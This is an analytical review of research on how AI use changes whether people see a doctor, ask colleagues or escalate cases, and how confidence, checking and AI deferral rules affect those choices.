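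These figures do not show how many people would have seen a doctor without AI. Some had questions that didn't need a doctor, and others would have struggled to see one anyway. Among AI users with low incomes, 32% told KFF that the cost of health care was a major reason for using AI, and 25% said access to care was a major reason. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which draws on the same poll, reports that 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured adults.

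A difference like this can make AI seem to keep people away from doctors even when it has no effect. Suppose one adult in ten is uninsured, and insured people see a doctor for 60% of their health problems and uninsured people for 30%, whether or not they ask AI. With the poll's rates of AI use, users would see a doctor for about 56.2% of their problems and non-users for 57.4%. Insurance alone would explain only a small gap, but the circumstances in which people ask could explain a much larger one. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) notes that patients use ChatGPT to fill gaps in access, especially far from hospitals and after clinics have closed.

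The bias can also make AI seem to increase doctor visits. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* describes AI users as resembling "healthcare superusers", who use more care than other people. A survey that simply compared users with non-users might then find more doctor visits among users because people who see doctors often are more likely to use AI, not because AI led them to go.

The insurance marketplace eHealth directly asked people who use AI for health advice how the advice had affected them. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports that 37% said it had led them not to get care, 30% said it had led them to get care, and 27% said it had changed nothing. People aren't very good at knowing what they would otherwise have done, so I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 37% and 30%. But the answers suggest that AI doesn't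 push everyone in the same direction.

### Studies that counted visits

Cotte and colleagues compared people's plans with what they did. Participants used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits within two weeks of using it and emailed people who had none. The study recorded both a plan and an outcome for 717 people.

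| | Planned before using Ada | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | – |

Cotte and colleagues describe a net shift towards less urgent care, as 28.9% of people ended up with less urgent care than they had planned and 17.2% with more urgent care. The shift came mostly from people who saw a primary care doctor instead of a specialist. Emergency visits rose, although they mention a reduction in their discussion section, and the share of people who managed without any professional barely changed.

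Ada's report probably didn't cause the shift from specialists to primary care, because slightly more people planned to see a specialist immediately after reading it than before. The app then showed them links to services such as video consultations, and the convenience of those links may explain much of the shift.

The visits look fairly appropriate. The reviewing doctors could judge the later visits of 29 people who had dropped a plan to seek emergency care, and they found that 27 had not needed it. They also considered 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally planned one. But the study had no control group, and symptoms can improve or worsen over two weeks without an app. The data also include people who stayed at home only if they answered the email, and some of the authors work for Ada's maker.

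Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital sent a random half of them a link to a medical chatbot. Only 17% of those sent the link used it. Attendance was about the same in both groups.

We can learn little from this experiment about people still deciding whether to see a doctor, because everyone in it had already booked. It also can't rule out a modest effect on cancellations. With about 6,200 appointments in each group, the margin of error is roughly one percentage point. If one in twenty chatbot users had cancelled because of the advice, attendance in the whole group would have fallen by less than that.

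Access to the chatbot did change hospital care, making patients 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a diagnostic test (from a baseline of 23%) and 4.6 points less likely to receive a prescription (from 87%). When the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings to medicines. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could get a company sued, while someone else pays for a needless test. The same incentive should make chatbots quick to recommend a doctor. However, patients with access were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference that was only marginally significant.

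### More visits and more missed emergencies

AI can keep some people from care they need while also causing many needless clinic visits. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, 500 need only rest and ten have an emergency. At the error rates that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, the chatbot would advise about 325 of the 500 to see a professional and tell five of the ten to wait a day or two. If everyone followed this advice but would otherwise have made the right choice, about 325 more people would seek care and half of the emergencies would arrive late. The real effects would be smaller, because some of the 325 would have gone anyway and people often ignore advice.

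For people who can easily see a doctor, I think general chatbots are more likely to raise the number of visits than to lower it. Most people with minor symptoms would otherwise stay at home, so a chatbot can only move them towards more care, and the chatbots in these tests were much more likely to recommend an unnecessary appointment than an unnecessary trip to an emergency department. The surveys give some reason to doubt this, because many people say they skipped a visit. But those visits may not have been needed, and none of the surveys checked.

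The net effect may be different for people who can't afford a doctor or can't get an appointment. Advice to see a doctor can't raise their visits much unless it persuades them to pay or travel, but reassurance can still stop them from seeking care when they otherwise would have. A trial that offered a chatbot only to insured patients near a clinic could therefore find an increase in visits while excluding the people whom bad reassurance would harm most.

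## Do workers ask colleagues and managers less once they have AI?

Workers with AI seem to ask it many routine questions instead of asking a colleague. This doesn't always reduce contact between colleagues. In one randomised field experiment, employees with an AI assistant dealt with more of their co-workers. None of the studies in this section counted how often workers handed a case to someone more senior.

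A support agent might ask a colleague where to find a setting (a routine question), ask someone to check a plan (a second opinion), or pass a case or decision to a supervisor (a formal escalation). AI can often answer the routine question and can offer its own opinion, but it can't approve an exceptional refund if company rules reserve that for a supervisor. An agent could therefore stop asking colleagues routine questions and still escalate as many refunds as before.

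### Customers who ask for a manager

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study in this area, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The AI suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

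Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. In the average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had just gained access with agents who lacked it, and adjust for lasting differences between them.

Agents with AI resolved 15% more issues per hour. Customer requests for a manager fell gradually from about 6% of chats before agents had AI to roughly 4.5%, a drop of almost 25%. The drop seemed larger for less skilled and less experienced agents, although those estimates are imprecise.

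Gilbert + Tobin's summary presented this result as a fall in escalations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted requests partly because they lacked data on actual escalations and partly because they thought requests better reflected customers' confidence in an agent's competence or authority.

We can learn very little from this result about how often agents themselves choose to ask for help. Suppose that in 1,000 chats without AI, customers ask for a manager in 60, and the agent chooses to consult a supervisor in 100 others. With AI, the 60 requests fall to 45. The 100 consultations might fall to 50 because the AI answers the agents' questions, or rise to 120 because its suggestions raise doubts. The study would report the same 25% drop in customer requests in both cases.

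Some indirect evidence suggests that agents needed less help. AI shortened chats by 15% for the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% for the most familiar ones, after adjustment for how common each problem was overall. The researchers suggest that, without the AI's links, an agent with an unfamiliar problem might have had to put the customer on hold and search for an answer. Some of those searches would probably have ended with a question to a colleague, and knowledge-hierarchy theory predicts fewer such questions when answers become easier to get. But agents with AI also handled more chats per hour, which gave them more chances to get stuck.

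*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help from other people, apparently because they felt better equipped to cope. The survey shows only a correlation, and people who rarely ask for help may simply like working with AI.

We also can't tell whether the right customers reached a manager. Customers generally ask for one when they are frustrated and doubt that the agent can help. The AI's developers trained it to favour empathetic replies, so it could have reduced these requests by making the conversation more pleasant, even if the problem remained.

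In an experiment on Taobao, higher customer satisfaction did not mean that more problems were solved. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave human agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Customers gave higher ratings on average, but came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the best agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. At the American company, the share of chats that agents resolved rose slightly, which is a little more reassuring, though its subcontractors did not record resolutions for everyone.

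### Routine questions

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). When staff had questions they would once have taken to colleagues, they now asked Claude first. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, but also said they asked far more questions than before.

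Because the employee now asks more questions overall, their questions to colleagues may not have fallen by 80–90%. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50 in total, with 80% going to Claude, still asks colleagues 10. If 90% go to Claude, they ask colleagues five. Another employee did report depending on their team 80% less, but said the remaining 20% was crucial. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together.

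Claude also let people do work that they would otherwise have left to a specialist. One backend engineer, who worked on the parts of the software that users don't see, built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. The engineer thought it was much better than anything they could have made alone. Doing without the specialist is fine as long as the result is as good as the specialist's would have been.

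These staff are unusually keen users at a company that sells the product, and their answers were not anonymous. They were using models from mid-2025. Much better models are available now, so the staff may take even more of their questions to Claude.

A much larger survey gives weaker evidence. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of regular AI users now ask a chatbot things they would previously have asked a colleague. The figure comes from a 2026 survey of more than 22,000 employees by MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training. It doesn't distinguish people who take one question a month to a chatbot from people who no longer ask colleagues anything. The answers also depend on people's memory of how they used to behave. MyIQ warns that the findings don't establish that AI weakens workplace relationships.

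Workers seem to choose AI over colleagues more often for convenience than to avoid embarrassment. Newser summarises a 2025 survey of 31,000 workers by Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Asked why they had used AI instead of a colleague, 42% mentioned that it is available around the clock and 17% that it doesn't judge them.

Embarrassment may matter more to people in a new job. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey that followed more than 400 people who had been with their organisation for less than six months. Newcomers who wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, perhaps because asking also shows initiative. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI.

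Zhao gives no effect sizes, and the survey can't show what the second group would have done without AI. If they would have asked a colleague, AI reduced the number of questions colleagues received. If they would have guessed instead, AI gave them help they would not otherwise have had.

### Second opinions

The best experimental evidence that workers ask colleagues less when they have AI is about second opinions. Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing tasks for a presentation due that day, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. For each scenario, they rated whether they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 0.24 points lower with AI.

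| Task in the scenario | Change in rating with AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a piece of work | −0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Looking up information | −0.12 (not significant) |

In the scenarios about looking up information, the worker had already looked it up, with or without AI, and participants only said whether they would then want a colleague's feedback. The experiment can't show how many people would have asked a colleague in the first place, so the small change it found for these tasks doesn't necessarily conflict with the interviews at Anthropic.

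The effect is modest, and average ratings stayed above the middle of the scale even with AI. The participants used AI regularly and did not distrust it, so the effect might be smaller among other workers. More importantly for escalation, the imagined colleague was a peer with similar experience, and people may be quicker to skip a peer's opinion than an expert's.

Workers with AI may lose little by skipping a brainstorming session with colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one person from the commercial side, and half of each group had AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Their proposals also balanced technical and commercial concerns, which normally takes people from both departments.

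However, the AI helped mainly by improving the ideas, and people's judgement was still useful for choosing among them. This suggests a colleague's opinion is harder to replace when a worker needs a plan judged. A chatbot that has only what the worker typed is also a weaker check than a colleague who knows the project.

In MyIQ's survey, 59% of workers said they ask colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI. If the survey is right, many workers could be at risk of acting on AI proposals that a more experienced colleague would reject. For example, a security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. The security engineer had enough experience to see the problem, but a junior engineer who had stopped showing plans to senior colleagues might have gone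 ahead with it.

Some people check their work more when they use AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study, quotes a worker who used AI for most of her work and usually double-checked the results with her supervisor, who was not keen on AI. A worker who trusts an AI draft less than her own work has a new reason to ask for a second opinion.

People also seem more willing to seek feedback when colleagues can see their AI conversation. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, willingness was about 0.31 points higher when people had used AI in a shared workspace than when they had used it privately. Participants explained that colleagues would already know the background and could see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. Giving the AI access to the company's documents made no significant difference.

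### Why contact between colleagues can increase

A field experiment at a European technology services firm found that AI increased contact between colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams, some randomly assigned to use an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own information and the rest working as usual.

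After three months, the researchers compared how many direct connections people had (their degree centrality) in two networks, one for working together and one for sharing knowledge. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* gives the average changes.

| Change in connections per person | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | +7.8 | +1.1 |
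| Knowledge sharing | +5.2 | +0.8 |

The assistant added about 6.7 collaboration connections and 4.4 knowledge connections per person. Employees with the assistant reached out to more colleagues, and colleagues also sought them out more.

Büchsenschuss and colleagues propose two explanations. The assistant may do some of a person's routine work, leaving more time for collaboration. It may also make people more useful as sources, since someone who can quickly find a customer's history has more to tell others. In place of the first explanation, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier abstract by the same researchers, proposes that AI acts as a "translator" and makes it easier to work together. The main results are the same in both versions, so we probably can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

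Technical support staff ("specialists") gained more knowledge connections than sales staff ("generalists"). HCL Review suggests that AI can replace salespeople as a source of routine information but can't easily replace deep technical expertise. Sales staff gained more in output, each handling about 3.6 more projects, an increase roughly 2.5 projects larger than that of specialists.

The extra projects may explain some of the extra questions. Suppose a salesperson has 10 projects and asks technical support two questions about each, for a total of 20. With AI, the salesperson takes on 13.6 projects and asks 1.6 questions about each, for a total of about 22. Technical support gets slightly more questions overall, even though the salesperson asks a fifth fewer about each project.

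*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) reports a similar pattern among social and behavioural scientists. By 2025, those who wrote with AI had about 17% more coauthors a year than matched researchers and published about 36% more solo papers. Both could rise because they published more papers overall. These researchers chose to use AI, though, and ambitious people may do so just when they are expanding their work.

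The network results don't show that employees escalated more, because they count the colleagues each employee connected with rather than the number of questions they asked. Someone who used to ask one colleague twenty questions and now asks six colleagues one question each has more connections but asks far fewer questions. Employees in the study also exchanged knowledge more often, which makes such a drop in questions less likely, but exchanging knowledge with a colleague is different from handing over a case.

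Some of the new contact may also have been about the AI itself. Workers interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* described swapping tips about AI tools with colleagues, and for some this became a natural topic in weekly meetings. These conversations could fade once the tool is no longer new. The firm's leaders had also endorsed the assistant and provided training, so a company that only hands out chatbot accounts might not see the same increase.

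### What juniors may learn or miss

Juniors usually have the most questions, and the answers are part of their training. At Anthropic, one senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Other staff worried about losing what people pick up by accident. Claude often goes straight to a fault, while an engineer who tracks it down by hand also reads a lot of unrelated code and learns how the whole system works.

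Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether agents learn from the customer support AI by looking at chats during outages, when it gave no suggestions. After one month with the AI, agents handled these chats about as quickly as they had before using it, but after three months they were faster.

Only agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. This may be because agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. But these agents may also have been more eager to learn in general, and outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

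Agents at this company got little coaching from managers that the AI could replace. Managers met each agent once a week and could review only a small share of their chats. They often told agents to improve a number, such as their average handling time, without explaining how. With the AI, agents with two months' experience performed as well as agents without it who had more than six months.

An agent can handle chats faster without knowing which ones to pass on to a supervisor. For example, a new agent might ask a supervisor how to deduct money from an employee's pay. The supervisor asks what the deduction is for, learns that a court ordered it for child support, and takes over because a mistake could have legal consequences. The agent learns to look out for such cases. If an AI gives the correct steps without asking about the purpose, the agent may finish the chat quickly and never find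 out that the case was unusual. An AI could ask the same question, but the agent would still depend on it to do so.

Chow and colleagues' data don't really support their conclusion that AI puts junior workers' relationships with colleagues at greater risk than managers'. In the scenarios with AI, juniors were about 0.50 points less inclined than managers to seek help, but the comparison left out the scenarios without AI, so juniors may be less inclined to ask with or without it. The study also included only 21 managers.

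A newcomer who takes every small question to a chatbot may hardly know their supervisor, which could also make it harder to ask for help when something serious goes wrong. In Zhao's survey, asking AI helped newcomers work faster, while asking colleagues helped them feel that they belonged. Zhao recommends that mentors and newcomers agree early on which questions to take to AI and which to discuss with each other.

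## When does AI leave people too sure to ask, and when too unsure not to?

People tend to ask for help when they feel unsure. AI can therefore affect how often they ask by changing how sure they feel, even if their judgement gets no better or worse. People seem to handle a case themselves when the AI sounds confident or agrees with them, while disagreement or an unfamiliar tool can make them check it. But most of the experiments with AI measured accuracy or confidence, and only two of those below counted requests for a second opinion or a test.

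### Confidence and asking for help

People are usually more confident when they are right, which makes it hard to tell whether doubt or difficulty leads them to look for help. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018) separated the two with a visual task. Some decisions were hard because the evidence was weak, and others because it varied a lot. People were right equally often in both conditions but felt less sure when the evidence varied a lot. When 20 participants could look for more information before answering, they did so more often in the condition that left them less sure. A repeat with 50 people gave the same result.

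In a follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants could ask to see the evidence again. Lower confidence predicted more requests, and accuracy made no significant difference after the researchers controlled for confidence.

Asking to see a picture again differs from asking a supervisor, but Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung note in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* that confidence plays a similar role in recent models of how people seek information from each other.

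Suppose a nurse should escalate whenever her plan has more than a 20% chance of being seriously wrong. If her plans for one kind of case are right 70% of the time, she should escalate those cases. If an AI tool makes her 90% sure without improving her plans, she will keep those cases herself. If another tool makes her plans right 90% of the time but leaves her only 70% sure, she will escalate cases she could have handled. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* makes the same prediction about overconfident and underconfident people, but notes that direct evidence for it is scarce.

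### How well people judge their own work

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people who know how good they are at a task make better use of AI. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. These participants knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

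Participants' answers on the photographs without AI help showed how often each person was right and how far their confidence differed from their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, but people with low ability tended to be worse at judging themselves. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much if everyone were well calibrated.

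Participants in this experiment could not pass a photograph to an expert, but the AI was similar to an expert in that it knew more than most of them did. People who overrate themselves have less reason to accept better advice, so they would probably also escalate too little.

Using AI can also make people worse at judging their own performance. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research group METR in which software developers using AI took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes students who practised with a language model, then did worse in an exam without it and did not recognise the decline.

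People may use AI more than they realize. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%, and the researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort.

The students are the closest parallel to a frontline user. A support agent who learned the job with AI may overrate what they can handle when the AI is unavailable or doesn't cover the case. The developers misjudged their speed, but not necessarily the quality of their code. But in the Nigerian clinics, health workers felt more confident with AI even though their care plans contained almost as many errors as before.

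### Skipping the check without feeling sure

People can also accept an AI's answer without being convinced by it. Kunz and Le's 2026 paper *When Humans Stop Thinking* examines what they call AI complacency, in which employees deliberately skip checking AI-generated content. Its six experiments had over 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers.

People were more likely to accept AI output blindly when they expected nobody to check their work. This effect was much stronger when the task was demanding and they were juggling other work. They were also less willing to check the output when their tasks depended on other people's, perhaps because they assumed someone else would catch the errors. Neither overconfidence in AI nor a lack of technical skill was the main cause of blind acceptance.

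If Kunz and Le are right, telling staff that AI makes mistakes won't help much, because many already know. Making a named person responsible for checking should help more. Kunz and Le also found that holding people accountable for outcomes worked better than holding them accountable for following procedures, since staff can follow every procedure and still miss the error.

The distinction between complacency and overconfidence isn't entirely clear. Kunz and Le write that fluent AI output creates a false sense of security, which sounds a lot like overconfidence. The experiments were also about checking, and someone who skips a check may still escalate for another reason, such as an angry customer.

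### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Even people trying to get a case right can fail to notice that the AI is wrong. Researchers at Ohio State University gave 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses ten past intensive-care cases each. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

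Writing in AI Frontiers, the researchers report that participants told emergencies from other cases 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. If, without AI, their average concern was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 60% improvement would widen that 3-point gap to 4.8. A result 120% worse would turn it into −0.6, meaning that participants worried slightly more about the patients who were not in danger.

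The highlighted data did not protect participants from a bad prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and overwhelmed the effect of the notes. The researchers think the predictions changed how people assessed the patients, and that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They don't think participants were lazy or had handed the decision to the AI. Accountability would therefore probably help less here than it would with complacency.

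A nurse whose concern rating falls from 9 to 7 may still call a doctor. But large changes in concern would probably affect escalation in both directions, with false reassurance keeping nurses from escalating some emergencies and false alarms sending doctors to patients who don't need them. The total harm would depend on how often the AI makes its worst predictions.

### Showing evidence instead of an answer

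The same AI can mislead people more or less depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Groups of about 72 people each saw a different combination of an AI assistant's search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdict and confidence, while another group worked without help. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

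| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Those plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full answer helped most when it was right, but it did enough harm when it was wrong that people were not significantly more accurate overall. A wrong verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy on its own, but it did when the assistant added its reasoning or its confidence. Only the version with search results and quotations made people more accurate overall. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and the person has to work out what it means.

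People could also answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but the researchers counted this as a mistake. That might be the right answer in a service where people can ask an expert. An assistant that makes people guess when they should ask could therefore score better on this measure than one that helps them recognise their limits.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried two other kinds of help, again on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered wrongly. So showing the answers did no measurable harm here but did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. Participants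 also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

In the other version, the AI split each question into subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. This version did not show the same difference between questions the AI had got right and those it had got wrong. Hiding the AI's answers may not be the reason, however, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people saw its answers to the subtasks.

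The effect of subtasks also varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by about 42 points on difficult science questions, and did not change when people had to detect deception by an AI. The whole comparison used fewer than 200 questions from eight sources, so these figures are rough.

The deception tasks failed because the AI divided up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, without checking whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. A tool that guides a support agent through every step of a refund could similarly leave out a check for whether the request is fraudulent and should go to a supervisor. The agent might then complete each step correctly and feel sure that the case was finished.

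### Better advice and more tests

More accurate advice can still lead to more checking. The best evidence is the sore throat experiment in the review by Ba Srada and colleagues. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested 121 American telehealth providers on eight written cases, each with a photo of the patient's throat. The providers predicted whether the patient had strep and chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a strep test. Patients generally can't take that test during a video call, so recommending it sends them to in-person care.

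The first four cases came with the Centor score, a familiar checklist that estimates the chance of strep from the patient's age and symptoms. The other four came with an AI prediction and a randomly assigned explanation, which showed the AI's accuracy figures, the throat features behind its prediction, or similar past cases.

| | Centor score | AI, accuracy figures | AI, features | AI, similar cases |
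|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the tool | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% (not significant) |
| Trust in the tool, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 (not significant) |

Providers agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but with two of the explanations they trusted it less and ordered more tests. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Centor score is well known and that major medical organisations endorse it, while AI advice is unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the extra testing might fade as clinicians get used to the tool.

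In hindsight, the extra tests were unnecessary, because these patients did not have strep. But the providers didn't know that the AI was a mock-up the researchers had set to be right every time. Checking a new tool before relying on it is sensible, and with a real AI some of the tests would catch mistakes. The testing figures also leave out the patients who had strep, so they can't show whether providers sent more of those patients for a test.

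Other features of the experiment make the comparison with the Centor score less reliable. The Centor cases always came first and involved different patients, so the order or difficulty of the cases could explain some of the increase in testing. The score's estimated chance of strep also never exceeded 17%, even for patients who had it. A provider who believed that estimate would reasonably predict that the patient didn't have strep, which probably explains much of the 10% detection rate and makes the AI's advantage look too large.

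### When the AI and the user disagree

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) directly measured requests for a colleague's opinion. Nineteen veterinary radiologists reviewed 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings and could ask for a second opinion on any of them. Some saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray, and others saw them only after recording their own assessment.

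The radiologists who committed to a view before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first therefore gave some protection against bad advice, but it also made them less likely to treat disagreement as a warning. That could be harmful, because the AI was more accurate than they were overall. Seeing the AI's view first had little influence on diagnoses of critical or life-threatening findings.

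The total number of second opinions could still rise or fall. Suppose radiologists who see the AI's output before making a judgment disagree with it on 10 of 100 findings and ask a colleague about 30% of those, or three. Radiologists who commit to a judgment first might disagree on 20. They would make two requests if they asked about 10% of those, and four if they asked about 20%.

Agreement can stop people from questioning a wrong answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players, whose teams answered each question before seeing answers from two AI teammates. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were particularly prone to this. When humans and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was close to useless for showing who was right.

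The players had no expert to ask, so the effect on escalation is an inference. At least one of their AI teammates could still give them a reason for doubt, but a frontline user who consults a single chatbot gets no such warning if it makes the same mistake they did.

### What favours asking and what favours keeping the case

| Condition | Ask less | Ask more | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | People who have learned a little | People who know nothing, or much more | Measured requests for information, without AI |
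| Familiarity | Well-known tool | New tool | Measured requests for tests |
| Fluency | Polished, complete answer | Answer that leaves work for the user | Inferred from checking and accuracy |
| Doubt | AI sounds sure | AI shows doubt | Inferred from confidence |
| Order | User commits before seeing the AI | User sees the AI immediately | Measured second opinions, only when the user and AI disagreed |
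| Blame | Nobody answers for a miss | The user answers for a miss | Inferred from willingness to check |

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports that people with only brief knowledge sought more information 15 percentage points less often than people with none, and 22 points less often than people with longer knowledge. A chatbot can easily put a new health worker in that position by explaining just enough about a disease to make a diagnosis seem obvious.

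Experienced users may need different help. As the workers in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' study practised, their accuracy without AI rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. After this practice, quotations no longer helped them on the sentences where the AI had low confidence, and the full answer with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Fluent answers probably affect novices most. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, polished answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. If that feeling also prompts them to ask a colleague, removing it will also reduce escalation.

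Showing the AI's doubt should have the opposite effect, but a number alone may not be enough. In the main comparison by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, people relied too much on the AI's wrong verdicts even when they could see its confidence, which was never above 62%. A direct prompt to act may work better. In the Tanzanian clinics with oximeters, staff referred children with dangerously low oxygen much more often when they also had a step-by-step algorithm.

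Blame can make workers escalate too often or too rarely, because it changes how bad each mistake is for them personally. Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad for a worker as a needless escalation, so that escalating is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%. If managers punish misses so harshly that a miss feels 99 times as bad, the worker will escalate when the risk is above 1%. If the worker can instead say that the AI approved the decision, a miss may feel no worse than a needless escalation, and the threshold rises to 50%. The AI's advice and the worker's confidence could be the same in all three cases.

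## How can an AI system decide which cases to leave to a person?

An AI system that handles cases itself should leave a case to a person when the person is likely to do enough better to justify involving them. This requires estimating how often the AI would be wrong on such a case and how often the person would be. Many systems estimate only how often the AI would be wrong, which is easier, but they can then send people cases that people are unlikely to handle much better.

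### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which deals with machines that can either classify a pattern or refuse to. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of c. Answering has an expected loss equal to the AI's chance of being wrong, and deferring always has a loss of c, so the AI should defer when its chance of being wrong is greater than c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of confidence, so that the AI answers only when its confidence is above 1 − c.

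*Learning with Rejection* mentions extra medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative as typical costs of deferral. If a wrong refund decision costs a shop £50 and a support agent's time costs £5, deferring costs a tenth as much as an error (c = 0.1), so the AI should decide only the refunds it is more than 90% sure about.

Suppose 1,000 refund requests come in, and the AI has a 2% chance of error on 600 of them, 15% on 300 and 40% on 100. Working alone, it would make about 97 errors. With c at 0.1, it defers 400 requests and makes 12 errors on the rest. If the agent's time cost twice as much, c would be 0.2, and the AI would defer only 100 requests and make 57 errors on the rest.

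The deferral rule determines who should judge a case, whereas the escalation threshold depends on how likely the case is to be serious. An AI that is 99% sure a man is having a heart attack has no reason to leave the diagnosis to a person, but it should still escalate the case because he needs hospital care.

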